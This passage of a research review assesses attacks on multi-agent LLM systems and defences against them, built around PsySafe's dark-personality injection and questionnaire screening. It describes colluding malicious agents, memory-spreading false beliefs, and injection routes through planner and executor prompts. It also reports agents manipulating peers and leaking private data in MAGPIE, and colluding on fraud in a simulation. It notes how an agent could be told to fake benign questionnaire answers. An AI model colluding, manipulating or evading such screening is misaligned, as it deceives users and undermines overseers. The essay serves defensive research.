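Tao and colleagues tested groups of five agents, two of them malicious, that discussed each question for up to three rounds. They used 100 questions from each of five standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. An attack succeeded if it misled the group into a wrong answer. In the baseline attacks, the two malicious agents acted separately, either with an injected dark personality or with instructions to state false facts confidently. In Tao and colleagues' own attacks, the two worked together. They could endorse each other's claims to create a false consensus, gang up on one honest agent (targeted suppression),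 or reject everything any outsider said (group exclusion).

| Attack | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark traits, acting separately | 28.0% | 32.8% | 26.8% |
| False facts, acting separately | 31.6% | 32.4% | 47.4% |
| False consensus | 46.4% | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| Targeted suppression | 42.8% | 50.6% | 47.8% |
| Group exclusion | 43.8% | 43.8% | 54.4% |

Some of these answers would have been wrong even without an attack. The comparison doesn't include results without one, but the DeepSeek group answered 94.2% of questions correctly, close to its original level, once the defence had isolated the malicious agents in the false-consensus case. Ordinary mistakes therefore probably explain only about 6 of the 28 points for dark traits, and PsySafe's attack still does damage on 2025 models.

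The personality gave the attackers no clear advantage, however. Agents told to state false facts did about as well on two of the models and much better on the third. The comparison somewhat favours the agents stating false facts, because the attacks aimed to produce wrong answers, while PsySafe designed its personality to produce dangerous ones. The personality did better on programming with Qwen3-32B, succeeding in 54% of cases, compared with 38% for false facts.

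Tao and colleagues conclude that collusion generally raises the success rate by 5 to 15 percentage points over separate attacks. The gain depends heavily on which attacks are compared. On Qwen3-235B, targeted suppression beat dark traits by 21 points but beat false facts by only 0.4.

### From characters to connections

In GroupGuard's defence, an auditor agent records which agents support or question each other, looks for suspicious cliques, sets trap questions for their members and cuts off those who fail. It does not use a personality test. This approach follows work that treats a multi-agent system as a network, and *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the standard methods in that work.

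After each round of conversation, G-Safeguard turns every agent's statements, and the messages between agents, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A graph neural network, a model that learns from nodes and the links between them, then estimates the probability that each agent is under attack, taking its neighbours' messages into account. Finally, the system removes the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so in the next round they can still read other agents' messages but can't send their own.

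The experiments also give better evidence of spread than PsySafe's combined attack could, because only some of the agents began as attackers. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents, the success rate of a false-information attack on common-sense questions rose from 29.1% at the start to 45.9% after three rounds. With G-Safeguard, the final rate was 27.5%. On school mathematics with GPT-4o, the rate fell from 14.2% to 10.8% even without a defence. Agents may resist a false claim more easily when they can work out the answer themselves.

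*INFA-Guard* (2026) takes its three kinds of attack (misleading prompts, tools and memories) from G-Safeguard. *INFA-Guard* and GroupGuard both compare their own defences with G-Safeguard, making it a shared point of comparison, which PsySafe's tasks and danger rates did not become.

Men and colleagues explain why some attacks fail to spread through a network. In their simulated towns, agents with private memories chat in pairs for 150 rounds, while one attacker tries to spread a false belief about, for example, which food truck is famous for its tacos. The attacker adds text to its message to make it easier to retrieve from memory. In a town of 20 agents where anyone could talk to anyone, the attack misled agents in 69.5% of cases at its peak. When the agents were arranged in a line and could talk only to their neighbours, it misled them in 20.7% of cases, not far above the 13.3% of wrong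 answers in a town with no attacker.

When agents retell a message in their own words, the extra text disappears. After about three retellings, the false claim was no longer easy to find in memory. When Men and colleagues designed the text so that agents would copy it, the attack's success rate rose to 90.5% in the open town and 44.2% in the line. PsySafe's results on harmless tasks fit this pattern, since joint danger stayed much higher when Zhang and colleagues repeated their attack after every turn. In both studies, the harm lasted when the attacker's own text kept circulating, which suggests that a single exposure does not give agents a lasting new character.

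Other researchers have studied which agent is most vulnerable to attack. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites PsySafe among studies that examine only one route of attack, and compares several. In the systems it tests, a planner divides up the work and an executor carries it out with tools. With a GPT-5-mini planner and a GPT-5-nano executor, a harmful instruction succeeded 82.0% of the time when inserted into the planner's input and 60.6% when inserted into the planner's message to the executor. Attacks through the system prompt succeeded 84.4% of the time against the planner and 70.9% against the executor. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, system prompt attacks succeeded about 85% of the time against either agent.

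These results support Evil Geniuses' finding in ChatDev that corrupting an agent early in the process usually does more harm. They also weaken the argument that personality is the main danger. PEAR attacks an agent by stating a harmful task and linking it to the agent's current work, without giving the agent a dark personality. These attacks succeed most of the time on models two generations newer than those PsySafe tested.

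*Exposing Weak Links*, a 2025 study by Arora and colleagues, looks for vulnerabilities in how a system divides work and shares information. Li and colleagues report that it ran five designs through existing safety tests. On one test of risky programming, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a system in which a central agent delegates to others. *Evil Geniuses* had also found groups more vulnerable than single agents, but it had given attacks on groups twice as many steps. The newer result points in the same direction and did not require giving any agent a bad character.

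### Misconduct that nobody injected

PsySafe starts with an attacker, while several later studies examine whether agents can do harm together without one, or how much worse an attack becomes when agents cooperate. Jing Shao, PsySafe's corresponding author, helped make collusion a subject in its own right and is also the corresponding author on a July 2025 study of it by Ren and colleagues. Another 2025 project by Ren and colleagues, MultiAgentFraudBench, simulates financial fraud on social platforms. Li and colleagues report that when the fraudulent agents colluded, they defrauded 41.0% of the simulated population, about twice as many as without collusion. Testing agents one at a time would miss that difference because it comes from their cooperation.

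Li and colleagues also describe MAGPIE, a test in which agents must share enough information to finish a job while keeping some of it private. The test has no attacker, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was manipulative in 38.2% of cases and leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information, even with explicit instructions not to. Manipulation is one of the traits in PsySafe's questionnaire, and in MAGPIE an ordinary model showed it when the situation rewarded it.

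MAGPIE's result is hard to explain by injected personality. PsySafe's ablation shows that an immoral character can lead to harmful behaviour, but MAGPIE's agents manipulated one another without being given one. A defence that examines each agent before work begins, as PsySafe's Doctor does, would have found no injected character in these agents.

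## Do human psychological tests tell us anything about AI agents?

Even when someone has injected a bad character into an agent, a questionnaire is a useful safeguard only if its score helps predict how the agent will behave. Zhang and colleagues describe a strong correlation between agents' scores and their behaviour, and conclude that testing agents can reveal danger and help to prevent it.

### A correlation of 0.41

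The figure behind this claim is a point-biserial correlation of 0.41, calculated from the data on all four frameworks. The statistic measures how closely a number (here the psychological score) goes with a yes-or-no outcome (here whether the behaviour was dangerous):

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) · √(n₁n₀ / n²)

M₁ is the mean score in the n₁ dangerous cases, M₀ is the mean score in the n₀ safe ones, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and n is the total number of cases. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that the dangerous and safe cases have the same average score.

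A correlation of 0.41 means that the score accounts for about 17% of the variance in behaviour. If half the cases were dangerous and the scores in each group followed a bell curve with the same spread, the best single cut-off would classify about 67% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. PsySafe reports a p-value of 0.0, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but in a large sample even a weak relationship can produce a p-value close to zero.

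A bigger problem is that PsySafe doesn't say whether the calculation mixes attacked and unattacked agents. The attack raises both the score and the rate of dangerous behavior, so mixing them would produce a correlation even if the score didn't predict behavior within either group. If every unattacked agent scored 30 and misbehaved 5% of the time, while every attacked agent scored 80 and misbehaved 40% of the time, the correlation across equal numbers of each would be 0.42, even though agents in the same group all have the same score.

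The correlation between scores and danger among attacked agents alone would settle the matter. PsySafe doesn't report it, but its averages give some idea of how closely the two are related.

| Framework and tasks | Attack | Mean score | Process danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, dangerous tasks | None | 31.1 | 31.2% |
| AutoGen, dangerous tasks | Human input | 32.1 | 76.9% |
| MetaGPT, harmless tasks | None | 33.6 | 0.0% |
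| MetaGPT, harmless tasks | Human input | 60.1 | 2.6% |

In AutoGen, the attack more than doubled the danger but moved the psychological test score by one point. In MetaGPT, it nearly doubled the score but caused hardly any danger. In a warning system, the first result would be a missed attack and the second a false alarm, the two kinds of error that matter most. However, these figures are averages from selected conditions, and other rows in the same results fit PsySafe's claim much better.

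### High scores from well-behaved models

PsySafe's comparison of ten models avoids the pooling problem, because the researchers attacked all of them. The table gives the results on harmless tasks.

| Model | Mean score | Process danger | Third-round joint danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b | 107.4 | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 13b | 103.3 | 63.3% | 8.3% |
| InternLM-20b | 100.6 | 78.3% | 3.3% |
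| Llama 2 70b | 100.0 | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3 | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 98.6 | 100% | 58.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.4 | 95.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.0 | 100% | 45.0% |
| Llama 2 7b | 70.0 | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 2 | 53.0 | 73.3% | 1.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored within a point of each other, but third-round joint danger was 0% with one and 58.3% with the other. GPT-3.5 scored lower than both GPT-4 Turbo and InternLM and had far more joint danger than either.

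At least one agent misbehaved in about four out of five tasks, so the high scores of GPT-4 Turbo and InternLM weren't simply false alarms. But the scores didn't indicate whether the second agent would misbehave too.

Across all ten models, the correlation between mean score and third-round joint danger is also 0.41. It falls to 0.07 without the two lowest scorers, Llama 2 7b and Claude 2, which needed an extra jailbreak and so took a different test from the others. Ten models are too few for a firm estimate either way, but among models that took on the dark character, higher scores did little to predict group behaviour.

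### Asking a deceitful character whether it deceives

The attack prompt describes the agent as deceitful, callous and disloyal. The agent then answers a questionnaire about whether it lies, exploits people and lacks remorse. If it answers yes, it may only be following the injected prompt, so the score could measure only obedience.

The models did more than repeat the injected character sketch. Four of the twelve items, those on narcissism, concern admiration, attention, status and special favours, which the sketch doesn't mention. An agent that gave the darkest answer to the other eight items and "not me" to these four would score 76. Eight of the ten models averaged more than that, so they must have agreed with some of the narcissism items too. They seem to have added traits that this familiar type of villain usually has.

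How fully a model adopts a dark character depends on its instructions. On harmless tasks, GPT-3.5 scored 58.8 when given only the dark character and 85.0 when also told to stay in character. The instruction to stay in character, given alone, produced a score of 33.6, about the normal level. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high scores of larger open models to their greater ability to follow the dark traits, an explanation that treats the score as a measure of role-playing.

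Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, found a similar sensitivity in seven newer models. They borrowed a method from research on people who distort their answers to get a job or influence a court. Most models scored lower on the Dark Triad when the prompt merely described a job selection or judicial review that rewarded a good impression. Most scored higher when the situation rewarded a bad impression, and an explicit instruction to look bad had a much stronger effect than the situation alone.

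Zhang and colleagues acknowledge some of these difficulties. They call the psychological evaluation of agents "not yet mature" and say it is still unclear how far an agent identifies with its injected traits.

### What a test needs before it can change subjects

A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is said to measure. Psychologists don't assume that a questionnaire that is valid in one human population is valid in another. They check that it gives consistent results in the new group, that its items relate to one another in the same way as before, and that its scores predict the behaviour they should.

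Researchers have run these checks on language models, but mostly with other questionnaires. Popa and colleagues mention the Dirty Dozen only in a list of human tests that they consider inappropriate to use directly on models. None of the critiques discussed here is about PsySafe, so applying them to its questionnaire is an inference. The only published doubts specifically about that questionnaire appear to be in PsySafe itself.

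Dark Triad tests on language models predate PsySafe. It cites an early version, from 2022, of *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, which appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2024. Li, Li and colleagues gave five models the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire of 27 statements that respondents rate from 1 to 5. To reduce the effect of wording, they presented each statement with its answer options in every possible order and sampled three replies each time.

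GPT-3.5 scored 3.26 for Machiavellianism, 3.34 for narcissism and 2.13 for psychopathy, compared with human averages of 2.96, 2.97 and 2.09 from ten studies with 7,863 participants. The other models also scored above the human average on every trait, except GPT-4 on psychopathy.

Li, Li and colleagues make a good case for wanting a test of this kind. A chatbot can manipulate a vulnerable person over a whole conversation without producing any sentence that a toxicity filter would catch. That is a reason to look for manipulation, but it doesn't establish that a questionnaire finds it.

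The results were also hard to reproduce. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) used the same Short Dark Triad and found that GPT-4 scored below the human average. It also reports that most models' answers varied too much across related items for their dark traits to count as stable. The two studies used different prompts, and perhaps different versions of GPT-4, which may explain the disagreement. If scores depend on such details, the test is a poor basis for saying that a model has dark traits.

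### The same questions, a different structure

Measurement invariance requires a test's items to relate to one another in the same way in every group. Two respondents with the same level of a trait should be equally likely to give any particular answer, whichever group they belong to. Formally, a test X of a trait W is invariant if F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where F is the distribution of answers, w is a level of the trait and v is a group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparing the scores of people and models isn't valid without measurement invariance.

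Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the answers with those of about a million people. Such questionnaires include reversed items, so someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". The models often agreed with both. On a five-point scale, bias towards agreement averaged close to zero in people, but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

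This matters for PsySafe because Sühr and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-3.5 used in its main experiments. Agreeing with any of the twelve items in PsySafe's questionnaire raises the dark-trait score, so the questionnaire can't distinguish a tendency to agree from a dark trait. That tendency may account for part of the roughly 30 points that unattacked agents scored, though nobody has checked.

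In a second experiment, the models answered a 60-item questionnaire while playing 100 different personas. In human data, the answers form five fairly separate groups, one for each trait. None of the models reproduced that pattern. On a standard index of how well the five-trait structure fits the answers, where 0.95 is acceptable, GPT-3.5 reached at most 0.36 and GPT-4 at most 0.58. People also fell short of 0.95, reaching only 0.71 on a comparable questionnaire, but they still scored well above both models.

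Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, did not reveal this problem. It rises when items on the same scale receive similar answers, and it was between 0.70 and 0.94 for the models. Researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. Sühr and colleagues warn that a flawed test could wrongly indicate psychopathic tendencies and lead to costly countermeasures. PsySafe's Doctor seems to run that risk, because an ordinary agent fails to meet its pass mark.

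*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) replies that researchers need not check the factor structure if a test is reliable, agrees with other tests of the same trait, stays distinct from tests of different traits, and predicts relevant behaviour. This is reasonable for anyone who wants a practical warning sign and is not interested in whether a model really has a personality, but the argument then depends mostly on how well the test predicts behaviour.

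### Do the answers predict behaviour?

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared the self-reported traits of twelve models with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving way to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, where chance would give 50%. Some large models did better, and the largest Qwen model matched the human direction in 82% of cases, the only result clearly above chance.

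They then told the models to be agreeable or self-controlled. The models' descriptions of themselves changed sharply, but their sycophancy and risk-taking changed little or inconsistently. This finding is the strongest evidence against using personality tests on agents, but it doesn't directly apply to PsySafe, because PsySafe's dark character clearly did change behaviour.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested models in a way closer to everyday use. They took 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies, and calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply. Human raters had already identified the values and traits each reply expressed. This let the researchers rank each model's values and traits by how likely it was to write replies expressing them, then compare that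 ranking with its questionnaire answers.

Two questionnaires on the same personality traits gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.77. Their correlation with the likely replies was only 0.26 for the longer questionnaire and 0.11 for the shorter one. People's questionnaire answers did help to predict which replies they identified with, so the replies weren't simply unrelated to the traits.

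Song and colleagues think models recognise what a question is about. The models could usually identify the trait behind a questionnaire item but almost never the trait behind a realistic reply. When the researchers rewrote the items of one personality questionnaire to make the traits less obvious, the traits explained 24% of the variation in answers, down from 49%. PsySafe's items are very obvious, since they ask outright about deceit and manipulation.

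A defender of self-reports could still object that the questions in human questionnaires are wrong for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses 300 new items about what models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five stable and reliable factors, so the questionnaire passed the internal checks that human tests often fail.

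The models' self-reports barely predicted their behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The average correlation between the self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. AI judges' ratings of the replies correlated with the human ratings at 0.51, so the replies did differ in ways that the self-reports could have predicted. For guardedness, the factor closest to safety, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings was −0.14. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity.

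Twenty-five models are a small sample, and the replies came from only 20 prompts. Contreras also compared different models, whereas PsySafe mostly compares the same model with and without an attack. A test that ranks models poorly might still detect when an attack changes one model's behavior.

In a side result more directly relevant to PsySafe, Contreras found that the models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated with the AI judges' ratings at 0.53 but with the human ratings at only 0.18. The evidence for this difference is a single, barely significant test. But PsySafe's main experiments used the same version of GPT-3.5 to answer the questionnaire and to judge the behaviour, so part of the 0.41 could reflect a shared bias. A large bias is less likely because PsySafe's judge agreed closely with its one human rater.

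### When self-reports do work

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *The Personality Illusion*, later found conditions under which self-reports do predict behaviour. It points out that broad traits predict particular actions weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The study therefore asked eleven models about specific behaviour, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether they were cautious.

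When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behavior was 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is within the range found in humans. Big Five scores did not predict behavior under the same conditions. Part of the failure that earlier studies attributed to the models therefore came from the questionnaire.

The effect was much weaker when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Only two of the eleven models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but didn't restore the correlation in any model that had lost it.

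Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that much of the same-conversation effect is priming. A model that has just read and answered questions about a policy tends to adopt it without being asked. When the link persists across separate conversations, it is more likely that training has shaped both the answers and the behaviour.

PsySafe meets one of these conditions but not the other. Its questionnaire opens with a statement that the agent's task has changed, and scores were lower after dangerous tasks than after harmless ones. Both suggest that the agents answered within the working conversation, with the injected text still in their context. However, the questions cover general traits rather than behavior in the task, such as whether the agent would plan a website that misleads its users.

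The shared context makes a correlation between test scores and behaviour easy to get but hard to interpret, because the injected text can push both in the same direction even if the agent has no lasting disposition. If the agents took the test after the work, their scores also weren't predictions. The Doctor does test agents before they act, but PsySafe doesn't report how well those earlier scores predicted how untreated agents behaved.

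Despite the common cause, the questionnaire can still help detect tampering with an agent's instructions. On harmless tasks, unattacked agents averaged between 29 and 34 in the four frameworks, and agents under the combined attack averaged between 77 and 88, so a cut-off of 50 would easily separate those averages. However, a developer could detect the tampering with less effort by comparing the system prompt with the original.

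The questionnaire would be more valuable against an attack that leaves the system prompt alone, but it failed to detect the danger from this kind of attack in AutoGen. An attacker who knew about the test could also tell the agent to give modest answers. Nobody appears to have tried this against PsySafe, but most of the models that Popa and colleagues tested gave answers that made them look better without being told to.
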